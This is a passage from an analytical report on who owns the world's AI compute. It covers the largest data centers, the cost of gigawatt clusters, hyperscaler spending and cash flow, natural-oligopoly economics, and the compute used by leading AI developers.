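The 71% covers all AI chips. Among the largest sites, the order of owners is quite different. These are the five largest known data centers by computing capacity in Epoch AI's directory:

| Site | Owner of the chips | Power (megawatts) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
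| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

SpaceX has 30% of the compute at these five sites, though it had only about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Google, the largest owner overall, is not on the list. Its largest known site must have fewer than 769,000 H100e, less than a sixth of what Google owned at the end of 2025, so its chips are spread over many places. A list of sites cannot show whether Google can use those chips together for one training run, which matters more for frontier AI than whether they are in the same place.

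Shares also depend on the unit here. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has 23% of the power at these five sites but only 17% of the compute, because its chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt. The list's HHI of about 2,150 means very little, because any list with only five owners has an HHI of at least 2,000.

The company with the largest known site also changes often. Since August 2024, Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held that position, according to Epoch AI. The five-firm share has been much steadier, partly because one new campus can change which company has the largest site but adds only a few percent to the world's stock of AI compute.

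The directory is too incomplete to give a precise five-firm share of all large sites. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from December 3, 2026, puts its coverage at 46% of the AI compute in operation, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. At the low end, the missing sites would have more than twice as much compute as the listed ones. Most listed sites are in the United States, and researchers sometimes find a new one because it is next to a site they are already studying. The directory therefore probably overrepresents American companies that build in the usual places.

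Incomplete chip counts can be very misleading about individual owners. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia chips by owner, mainly from public disclosures. It lists about 461,000 chips of the H100's generation in operation, including 200,000 at SpaceX's Colossus 1. If the index were complete, SpaceX would own 43% of all such chips. But Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's table, so the index covers only about a ninth of them. The index lists 49,152 for Meta's main AI clusters, but Meta said in early 2024 that it aimed to have computing power equal to 600,000 of these chips by the end of that year.

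### The shift from public to private ownership

Estimates based on chip sales go back only to 2022. For earlier years, the best record is *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each system had at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. Companies owned less than 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest belonged to projects with both public and private owners or funding.

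In 2019, the leading system was Summit, a scientific research machine with 27,648 Nvidia chips at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025, the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 newer chips and over 50 times the performance. The performance of the leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, while that of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7. El Capitan, the largest public system in early 2025, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the gap to AI models gaining commercial uses, which let companies justify much larger investments than science budgets allowed.

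The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, so it can't be used to calculate a five-firm share for 2019. It probably covers government systems much better than private ones, because governments tend to publish details of their machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that the data may therefore understate the shift to private ownership.

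That is true if companies became more secretive over the period, but not if the bias stayed the same. If the dataset was always three times as likely to include a public system as a private one of the same size, correcting for this would raise the private share from 80% to about 92% in 2025, and from 40% to about 67% in 2019. Companies would then have owned most AI supercomputer capacity from the beginning, and the shift would be about 25 points, not 40. Either way, companies owned at least 80% of capacity by 2025.

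## The rising cost of a gigawatt cluster and who can pay it

Governments stopped being leading owners of computing power when the largest systems became too expensive for science budgets, and the same could happen to companies. In late 2026, a one-gigawatt data center costs around $40 billion to build and equip, and the owner has to replace most of what that money buys within about six years.

### What one gigawatt costs

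Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated in October 2026 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). The most expensive version uses Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks, cabinets that each hold 72 GPUs and cost about $7.5 million. A gigawatt is enough for 3,557 of these racks. Multiplying Bernstein's price for each part of a rack by the number of racks gives this breakdown:

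| Part | Cost (billions) | Working life |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $14.1 | 4–6 years |
| Memory and storage | $6.4 | 4–6 years |
| Networking | $4.2 | 4–6 years |
| Rest of the racks | $2.1 | 4–6 years |
| Land and buildings | $4.5 | Much longer |
| Power equipment | $3.2 | Much longer |
| Cooling plant | $1.8 | Much longer |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | $3.2 | Much longer |
| **Total** | **$39.5** | |

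The power equipment in this table does not include a power plant. A site that generates its own electricity, as SpaceX does with gas turbines at Colossus 2, costs more.

Cheaper chips barely change the cost of a gigawatt cluster. A system of 64 Google TPUs costs about $2.7 million, little more than a third of the price of a Rubin rack, but it draws only 80 kilowatts to the rack's 220. A gigawatt site therefore holds 9,783 of the TPU systems, and its computing hardware costs $26.3 billion, compared with $26.8 billion for Rubin racks. Google may still get more computation for its money, because these figures are costs per unit of power, not per unit of computation.

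Estimates like these change quickly. In late 2025, Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt site using Nvidia's previous generation of chips would cost about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). In June 2026, it expected a Rubin site to cost $47 billion, 卜 reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Bernstein cut that estimate in October, mainly because it lowered its forecast for the price of fast memory and assumed less storage in each rack. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion.

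Analysts also mean different things by a gigawatt. Bernstein counts all the power a site draws, including cooling, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) counts only the computing equipment's power, or IT power. On Bernstein's assumptions, $39.5 billion per gigawatt of total power is about $45 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put that site's cost in August at $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts of IT power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's older Blackwell chips, for which Bernstein's figure converts to $42 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

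Electricity is a small part of the yearly cost. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a high price for an industrial customer, a gigawatt of power used all year costs $1.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.3 cents and a site running at 71% of capacity, which puts electricity for a gigawatt of IT power at about $0.6 billion of a total yearly cost of $8.5 billion.

Most of the $8.5 billion is the cost of the equipment, spread over its life. Epoch AI multiplies each purchase by a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the price that the owner has to earn back every year to cover the purchase and pay its investors a return. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. Applied to Bernstein's prices, it gives:

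Hardware: $26.8 billion × 0.24 = $6.4 billion a year

Buildings, power and cooling: $12.7 billion × 0.13 = $1.7 billion a year

The hardware is 68% of the purchase price but 80% of the yearly capital cost, so the most important assumption is how long it lasts. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost of the whole site is $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Companies assume different lifespans. Google writes off its servers over six years, Amazon over five and Meta over four to five.

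An owner that replaced its hardware every five years at today's prices would spend about $107 billion on it over 20 years, including the first set. A company that raises $40 billion once can build a gigawatt site, but it needs a large, steady income to keep the site up to date.

### The extrapolation to 2030

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* fitted growth rates to 57 systems that were among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Their hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year and their power 2.0 times, which means that both roughly doubled every year. The number of chips grew 1.6 times a year. The extrapolation starts with xAI's first Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts in March 2025, and continues for five and a quarter years:

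Hardware cost: $7 billion × 1.9^5.25 ≈ $200 billion

Chips: 200,000 × 1.6^5.25 ≈ 2 million

Power: 300 MW × 2^(63 ÷ 13) ≈ 9 GW

The last line uses the more exact doubling time for power, 13 months, over the 63 months to June 2030. The $200 billion excludes the buildings, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates would cost another $90 billion.

Small errors in a growth rate become large ones over five years. The 90% confidence interval for cost growth is 1.8 to 2.1 times a year, which gives a projected cost of about $150 billion to $340 billion. The interval for power growth is wider and gives a range of 3.5 to 19 gigawatts.

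The first 20 months of data since then are above the trend. This table compares Colossus 2, the largest known site, with the point the trend should have reached by late November 2026:

| | Trend | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100e) | 970,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Total power, with cooling (GW) | 0.9 | 1.5–1.9 |
| Hardware cost (billions) | $21 | about $30 |

The hardware cost of Colossus 2 is a rough estimate that assumes the site's cost per megawatt has not changed since August and that hardware made up about two-thirds of that cost. On these numbers, Colossus 2 is about six months ahead of the trend in compute and cost, and about a year ahead in power. Epoch AI likewise finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, faster than the 13-month doubling time in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

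The comparison slightly favors Colossus 2. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers systems that can support large-scale training, while Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings as one data center whether or not a network connects them. Anthropic, SpaceX and the software company Cursor share Colossus 2, so no single developer has all of it.

Construction plans suggest that growth will slow. The largest site that Epoch AI expects to be finished by 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of that year. That is only 1.8 times what Colossus 2 has now, so the record would take about 20 months to double. With cooling, the campus would draw around 2.7 gigawatts, still slightly above the older trend. But the record would then have to more than triple in two years to reach 9 gigawatts by mid-2030.

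The Ohio campus that OpenAI plans to lease is big enough to set the record, but OpenAI expects construction to last until 2032. Some companies have built working data centers on empty land in under two years, so an unannounced site could still set the record in 2030.

Delays are common too. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt in 2026. By late November, only Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle campus had a gigawatt of IT power, though Oracle's site in Abilene was close to a gigawatt with cooling included. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects companies to build only half of all proposed data centers above 100 megawatts, and only half of those to reach their planned power. The projects on Epoch AI's list should do better, because the list leaves out those that have not started construction.

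A single 9-gigawatt site by June 2030 therefore looks unlikely. A company owning $200 billion of AI hardware across several sites seems much more plausible, and the largest companies already plan to spend enough to reach that total.

### What the largest companies spend

Forecasts of capital expenditure cover different groups of companies, so the totals are hard to compare. The market research firm TrendForce covers the most companies and forecasts the highest total, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The credit rating agency S&P covers six companies, according to Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026). Epoch AI's projection, which Bogaart and colleagues reported in June, and the financial data company FactSet's (2026) both cover the five hyperscalers.

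| Forecast | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October | Five hyperscalers, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |
| S&P, August | Five hyperscalers, SpaceX | | Over $1.3 trillion |
| Epoch AI, June | Five hyperscalers | $770 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| FactSet, July | Five hyperscalers | Over $690 billion | |

The four Chinese companies explain only part of the gap between TrendForce and the others. Forecasts also rose during the year, and Wall Street's average estimate for 2026 went from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). FactSet uses fiscal years, some of which end months before December. S&P's figure is presumably for the single year 2027.

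None of these totals is purely for AI. Amazon's planned $220 billion for 2026 includes spending on robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

A $40 billion site is less than a fifth of Amazon's budget for the year. At Bernstein's current price per gigawatt, nine gigawatts would cost about $356 billion, or $119 billion a year over three years of construction. That is a little more than half of what Amazon is spending now. Google's parent Alphabet bought more than $51 billion of property and equipment in the third quarter alone, so it could also afford a nine-gigawatt system. By contrast, a single gigawatt would cost CoreWeave nearly eight times its 2025 revenue.

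### Free cash flow

The hyperscalers used to pay for this spending from their own earnings, but several no longer can. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure (spending on property and equipment) at the five hyperscalers had grown about 70% a year since early 2023, while operating cash flow (the money their operations bring in) had grown about 23%. It projected that their total capital expenditure would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that this had already happened in the second quarter.

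Amazon's free cash flow fell to negative $42.4 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, from positive $14.8 billion a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Its operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion, but its net spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, to about $211 billion. The company expects to spend considerably more in 2027, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

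By August, Alphabet had reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow as a public company, according to Orion. On Epoch AI's trend, its spending would not have overtaken its cash flow until around the start of 2027. Alphabet burned more cash in the third quarter, and its shares fell sharply. Oracle's free cash flow had reached minus $23.7 billion by June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

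Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive in August. If current trends continue, Meta's spending would overtake its cash flow in the third quarter of 2027, and Microsoft's would do so a year later. S&P is more pessimistic and expects all six companies in its forecast, including Microsoft and Meta, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

All five hyperscalers are still profitable, and Amazon's operating margin in the third quarter was the highest in its history. A company pays for a server up front but deducts the cost from its profits over several years, so it can run out of free cash while its profits grow.

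With negative free cash flow, hyperscalers now need outside money to keep growing at this pace. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder. Investors still prefer to lend to companies like these, but they can also fund newcomers, which had no access to the cash that Amazon and Google used to spend on themselves.

### Whether more expensive clusters mean fewer owners

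If the best AI systems need ever more expensive clusters, it seems to follow that fewer companies will be able to own them. That conclusion depends on three premises: that frontier AI needs one very large site, that costs rise faster than the capital available, and that companies cannot pool smaller amounts of capacity. (Whether size also makes each unit of compute cheaper is a separate argument.)

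The largest training runs have not needed the full capacity of the largest systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that from 2019 to 2025, the leading company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, not counting preliminary experiments.

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. In one common method, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes to the model. Connections between sites are much slower than the network inside a cluster, so the sites may have to exchange changes less often, which can make training less efficient. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 this way, and OpenAI reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5. The method suits Google's data centers, since the largest of the 17 Google sites in Epoch AI's June data had only about 310,000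 H100e. Inference, which used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, needs large sites even less.

Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents, more than any site has today. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that limits on power at a single location would push developers to train across several sites. Splitting a run makes it easier to find enough power, but the developer still needs the same number of chips. A company's total compute would then matter most, so a small company would be no better off.

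The cost of the largest system has grown by a factor of 1.9 a year, while the hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown by a factor of 1.7 and their operating cash flow by a factor of 1.23. A company that relied on its own cash would therefore fall behind.

The price of a fixed amount of computation is falling, though. Chips deliver 37% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Tech Jacks Solutions. By Bernstein's figures, a Rubin rack costs 1.8 times as much as the Blackwell rack it replaces but does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion at its present size. If the cost of a whole site fell as fast as the cost of chip performance, the same amount of compute would cost about $13 billion in late 2030.

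This helps companies that can accept being a few years behind, but not those that want to stay at the frontier. The performance of the leading systems grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. If each dollar buys 1.37 times as much performance as it did the year before, the cost of keeping up still grows by a factor of 1.8 each year. Cheaper computation should increase the number of companies with large clusters without making it easier to own the largest one.

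Outside capital for gigawatt clusters has been easier to find than their rising cost suggests. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion infrastructure program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, and developers of five data centers borrowed another $15.2 billion. A company created for the deal buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The definition used here counts them as Anthropic's, so Anthropic is becoming the owner of a gigawatt of compute that it could not have paid for itself.

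Anthropic raised this money with help from Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs and agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent only $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. A newcomer without a rich supplier behind it would probably raise less and pay higher interest. In a May article about a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, The Information reported that capital, not chips, was becoming the main bottleneck. These smaller companies depend on outside money, so capital may well be the main limit for them even if it isn't for Anthropic or Amazon.

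Anthropic's program is also evidence that capacity can be pooled. Its five data centers have between 168 and 430 megawatts each and 1,428 megawatts in total, more than the IT power of Colossus 2. None of the developers building them could offer Anthropic a gigawatt alone, but they are building at the same time, each with its own land, permits and grid connection.

These developers pool buildings and power, but a single company controls the chips. Pooling chips from several independent owners is harder because the owners would have to agree on who gets priority, and their machines may need different software. Google trained Gemini on its own hardware, so that case shows only that one owner can combine chips at several sites.

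The rising cost of the largest cluster therefore limits who can own it, but has little effect on the five-firm share, because even Colossus 2 has only about 3% of the world's AI compute. The share depends more on total spending, and S&P generally assumes in its models that growth in the hyperscalers' capital expenditure will slow from 2028. If other companies could still raise money then, the five-firm share could fall even as the cost of the largest cluster kept rising.

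## The natural oligopoly argument

Even if many companies can raise the money for AI hardware, the largest owners could push the others out if greater size lowers the cost of each unit of compute. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Water is a common example, because a second set of pipes under the same streets would be expensive and wouldn't supply any more water. A natural oligopoly is a market where costs allow only a few companies to be profitable, even if nothing stops others from entering.

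Making frontier models and owning compute are separate markets with different costs, though people often apply these ideas to AI as a whole. A developer pays to train a model once, so the training cost per user falls as the model gains users. A compute owner has to buy about twice as many chips to serve twice as many customers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was a leading developer of frontier models but owned almost no compute.

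### How many companies a market can support

The textbook way to calculate this comes from the economist John Sutton. Sutton (2007), in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, first published in 1991, combined theory with studies of twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets out the simplest case. Buyers spend a fixed total, S, whatever the price (economists call this unit-elastic demand). There are n identical companies, each with a fixed cost F and a cost c for every unit it makes. Each company decides how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. The result is:

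Price = c × n ÷ (n − 1)

Each company's profit before fixed costs = S ÷ n²

Each company gets 1/n of the sales, and 1/n of the price is profit, which is why n is squared. New companies keep entering until this profit only just covers F, so the number that survives is:

n = √(S ÷ F)

Suppose buyers spend $400 billion a year and each company has fixed costs of $100 billion a year. Two companies would each earn $100 billion, exactly enough. If a third entered, each would earn only $44 billion and lose money. The table shows what happens when the market grows:

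| Case | S (billions a year) | F (billions a year) | Companies | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $400 | $100 | 2 | 2 × c |
| Market quadruples, fixed cost stays the same | $1,600 | $100 | 4 | 1.33 × c |
| Market quadruples, fixed cost does too | $1,600 | $400 | 2 | 2 × c |

In the second case, a market four times as large supports only twice as many companies, because extra competition lowers the price. Fiercer competition would mean the market supports even fewer. If the companies sold the same product and undercut one another, the price would fall to c, and only one company could cover its fixed cost.

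A fixed cost of $100 billion is more realistic for a future frontier developer than for an owner of compute. An owner spends most of its money on chips and buildings, and it buys fewer of them if it has fewer customers. Its fixed costs are mainly for designing its chips, data centers and software. If those came to $4 billion a year, the same $400 billion market would have room for ten owners.

### Costs that companies raise to win

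In the last row of the table, F rises because the companies choose to spend more. Sutton's theory depends on distinguishing two kinds of sunk costs, meaning money a company can't get back by leaving the market. Technology or the law sets exogenous sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Companies choose how much to spend on endogenous ones, such as advertising and research, to attract customers. A bigger market makes winning more valuable, so the companies already in it spend more, and the extra revenue doesn't make room for newcomers.

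Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, illustrates this with a model by the economist Richard Schmalensee. If company i spends Aᵢ on advertising, its share of the market is:

Share = Aᵢ^γ ÷ (the sum of A^γ over all companies)

The exponent γ measures how strongly customers respond to the spending. If γ is 1 or less, the number of companies keeps rising as the market grows. If γ is between 1 and 2, the number cannot exceed γ ÷ (γ − 1), however large the market becomes. The limit is five companies when γ is 1.25, three when it is 1.5 and two when it is 2.

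Sheldon thinks genetically modified crops may be an example of a natural oligopoly. In the 1980s, the industry had many small start-ups. In the 1990s, companies needed to combine genes, methods for inserting them and high-quality seed lines, which raised the cost of competing, and large companies bought many of the start-ups. From 1998, six companies ran over 80% of US field trials of these crops.

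Buyers don't necessarily lose from this kind of concentration. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) simulates a market in which about three companies remain when they start to compete on quality. As the market grows further, the number of companies slowly falls and the price rises, but quality improves faster, so buyers get more for each dollar. This does little to reassure people whose concern about AI is concentrated power.

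The escalation story fits frontier developers well, because training with more compute generally produces a better model, but it fits owners of compute less well. A customer that wants 100,000 connected chips may prefer the largest owners, but one that needs a hundred gains little from a supplier with five million chips rather than half a million. Sheldon also describes Sutton's later work, which found that heavy spending need not lead to concentration when a market consists of separate segments and success in one does not take customers from the others.

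The spending race between AI developers can still affect who owns compute. Google and Meta buy chips for their own AI divisions, so they own more compute when they try to outspend rival developers. OpenAI's increased spending has mostly added to the chips owned by the companies it rents from.

### What happened in the market for models

In the best-known application of these ideas to AI, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. Training GPT-4 had cost over $100 million, while each answer cost very little, so the developer with the most users would have the lowest average cost. When several companies train large models for the same tasks, they also duplicate that expense. Vipra and Korinek expected a few leaders at the frontier and intense competition behind it.

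A year later, the same two economists described a different market in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). They counted 16 AI labs with models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI had cut the price of its output by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. xAI had reached third place in a ranking of developers 17 months after its founding, and Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

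Korinek and Vipra did not abandon the natural oligopoly argument, which they published in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025. They argued that the cost of a state-of-the-art model was rising so fast that a market of any given size could support fewer and fewer developers. But the market was also growing, and they could not tell whether its size (S in Sutton's notation) or the cost of a model (F) would grow faster.

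New developers have continued to enter the market so far. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. Most of the 47 are probably far from the frontier, so a better measure is the number that offer the best performance available at some price. That number rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer usually kept that position for only a few months.

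Low prices could also be a sign that the market will consolidate. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that competition from free, downloadable models pushes prices toward the cost of running a model, while developers' fixed costs remain enormous. If so, some developers will have to merge or close. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms competed fiercely and took heavy losses for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

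This is at most indirect evidence about compute, because a shakeout among developers that rent their chips would change who uses the chips before it changed who owns them. The OECD is more worried about cloud computing, because of its scale economies and sunk costs. It cites an estimate that three providers had 74% of the global cloud market in 2023, though that includes ordinary cloud services as well as AI.

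### What a large owner saves

SemiAnalysis estimates that an hour of H100 time costs a hyperscaler $1.17 and a neocloud $1.55, or about 32% more. Supporters of the natural oligopoly argument explain such a gap in several ways, not all of which depend on size.

Bulk purchasing is the simplest advantage of scale. Hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for servers than neoclouds do, and computing hardware accounts for about 80% of the yearly capital cost of a site, so the discount reduces that capital cost by 4% to 8%. The discount may not grow much further with size. Nvidia also has a reason to limit it, since some of its largest customers design competing chips and Nvidia would benefit from having more buyers.

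Cheaper capital saves about as much. Anthropic's lenders, for example, charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the debt it did not. The yearly payment on a loan at interest rate r over n years is:

Payment = amount × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

If the hardware at the $39.5 billion gigawatt site in Bernstein's estimate lasts five years and everything else lasts 20, the owner would pay about $7.4 billion a year at 5.75% and $8.1 billion, or 10% more, at 8.5%. But larger companies are not always more creditworthy. A small company with a rich backer can borrow cheaply, while Oracle is a hyperscaler with negative free cash flow. The OECD still expects large, integrated companies to cope better if financing becomes harder to get.

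Hyperscalers' server discounts and cheaper capital would together make a neocloud's costs about 15% to 20% higher than a hyperscaler's. Operating skill is a plausible source of some of the remaining gap, since a company that has run data centers for years should know how to install chips quickly and keep them working. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek found that demand for engineers who could build the server farms needed for frontier models far exceeded supply. Still, xAI had the world's leading AI supercomputer two years after its founding, so a rich newcomer can evidently hire the people it needs.

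A large owner may also keep its chips busier. If a workload needs 100,000 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 30,000, an owner that wants two standard deviations of spare capacity needs 160,000 chips. With nine such workloads that vary independently, the fluctuations partly cancel out, and the owner needs only 120,000 chips for each, which saves a quarter of the hardware. With 36 workloads, it needs 110,000 for each, which saves only another 8%.

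Google comes close to this ideal because it can move chips between search, advertising, cloud customers and AI research. The OECD similarly lists savings from combining AI with existing cloud services. But real workloads don't vary independently, since many people use AI during the same working hours. A single developer can also run research jobs when few users are online, and a neocloud can avoid the problem by renting out a whole site for a fixed fee.

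The last advantage is early access to electricity. The OECD warns that power plants and grid connections could become a source of market power, and a company that reserved its connections years ago can build while others wait. This advantage comes more from being early than from being large. Newcomers can lease sites from developers such as SB Energy or generate their own power, as SpaceX does. Since electricity is a small part of the total cost, paying slightly more for it would not drive an owner out of the market.

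### Google's TPUs and the economics of in-house chips

In-house chips are potentially the biggest advantage, because designing a chip is a true fixed cost. A company pays for the design and the software once and then saves money on every chip it would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The number of chips it needs to break even is:

Break-even number = design cost ÷ saving per chip

In-house chips suit the largest buyers. In a hypothetical case where a new generation cost $3 billion to design and each chip saved $5,000, a company would need 600,000 chips to break even. A company that needed only 100,000 would lose $2.5 billion.

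Part of the saving comes from avoiding a supplier's profit margin. Korinek and Vipra note that a company that makes its own inputs avoids paying one markup on top of another. Google avoids Nvidia's markup but still pays Broadcom.

Google has the volume. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarter's total. That is more than half the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. If the world is adding about 33 million H100e in 2026, TPUs now make up roughly a quarter of new capacity.

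According to Epoch AI, Google was the largest owner at that date mainly because of its TPUs. Without them, Google would have bought more Nvidia chips, but it would have had to compete with other buyers for them and pay Nvidia's price. The H100e figures may overstate Google's lead because they also don't account for differences in how stable each chip's software is.

The other hyperscalers are weaker evidence for the premise. Meta and Microsoft have plenty of money and enormous demand but make relatively few chips of their own, so money and demand are not enough to produce a successful chip. Both companies also became two of the four largest owners without needing one.

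The biggest weakness in the premise is that a chip designer can sell its chips. Google's design costs are the same whether it keeps a TPU or sells it to Anthropic, and every extra sale spreads them over more chips. Large fixed costs therefore give Google a reason to supply other owners. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data center GPUs, yet many companies own its chips. In-house chips raise the concentration of ownership only while the designer keeps most of them, and Anthropic's purchases suggest that Google will keep a smaller share in future.

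### Whether the savings are enough to exclude others

Sutton's price formula gives a rough idea of how much a cost gap matters. Suppose hyperscalers can provide an hour of H100 time for $1.17 and can add as many chips as they like:

| Hyperscalers selling compute | Price per hour | Neocloud's profit at a cost of $1.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.76 | $0.21 |
| 4 | $1.56 | $0.01 |
| 5 | $1.46 | −$0.09 |

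With Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all renting out compute, a typical neocloud would barely break even on these numbers. If Meta became a serious competitor too, neoclouds would lose money on every hour of compute they rent out. This is good evidence for the natural oligopoly argument, because a 32% cost difference is enough to keep neoclouds out of the market even if they can buy all the chips they want.

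In practice, the hyperscalers can't add as many chips as they like. While chips are scarce, customers will pay more than these prices, and less efficient owners can make a profit. Large owners also use much of their compute themselves, which leaves less to rent out. Owners outside the top five still had 29% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so the market had room for more than five. That share could shrink if chips became plentiful and the cost gap stayed as wide as it is now.

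High prices also attract new owners, especially if they can leave again without losing much. Polo explains this with the theory of contestable markets, in which the threat of temporary entry is enough to keep prices down. Suppose a chip works for t years and costs f for each of those years, and a company that leaves after one year can recover a fraction α of the chip's remaining value. Its cost for that year is:

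f × (α + t × (1 − α))

For a chip that lasts five years, the cost is f if the company recovers everything, 3f if it recovers half and 5f if it recovers nothing. Nvidia chips should be fairly easy to resell because many companies use them, but their value falls when a faster generation arrives. An entrant can reduce this risk by signing a long contract with a customer before it buys the chips, as CoreWeave does.

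The savings may also stop growing once an owner reaches a certain size, which economists call the minimum efficient scale. Nobody knows what it is for compute, but suppose it is as high as 5 million H100e, the size of Google's fleet at the end of 2025. The world had about 20 million H100e then, enough for four efficient owners. It should have a little over 50 million at the end of 2026, enough for ten. Even if annual additions stayed at 33 million, the 2030 stock would be around 185 million before any chips were retired, enough for 37.

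Economies of scale could push the five-firm share up only if the minimum efficient scale grew about as fast as the market. That could happen if suppliers give their best discounts to whichever buyers are largest at the time, or if each generation of chips costs much more to design than the last. The savings from steady use are less likely to raise the minimum efficient scale that quickly, because they shrink as an owner adds workloads.

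Sutton's formula can also show how growth affects the number of companies. Suppose a market has room for five companies at the end of 2026 and its revenue grows 1.7 times a year, as fast as the hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown. If each company's fixed costs grew 1.9 times a year, as the hardware cost of the largest AI systems has, the market would have room for only four by the end of 2030. If fixed costs grew 1.3 times a year, it would have room for eight or nine. The faster rate is plausible for developers, which have to pay for increasingly large training runs. For owners, it would mean that the cost of designing chips and data centers rose thirteenfold in four years, which seems unlikely.

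## AI developers as users and builders of compute

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay for much of the world's new compute, but so far they have mostly rented it. If they keep renting, their growth will add to the holdings of the companies they rent from. In 2026, both began projects that could make them large owners of compute.

### Compute used by the five leading developers

Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five best-supplied frontier developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals:

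| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's AI lab | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

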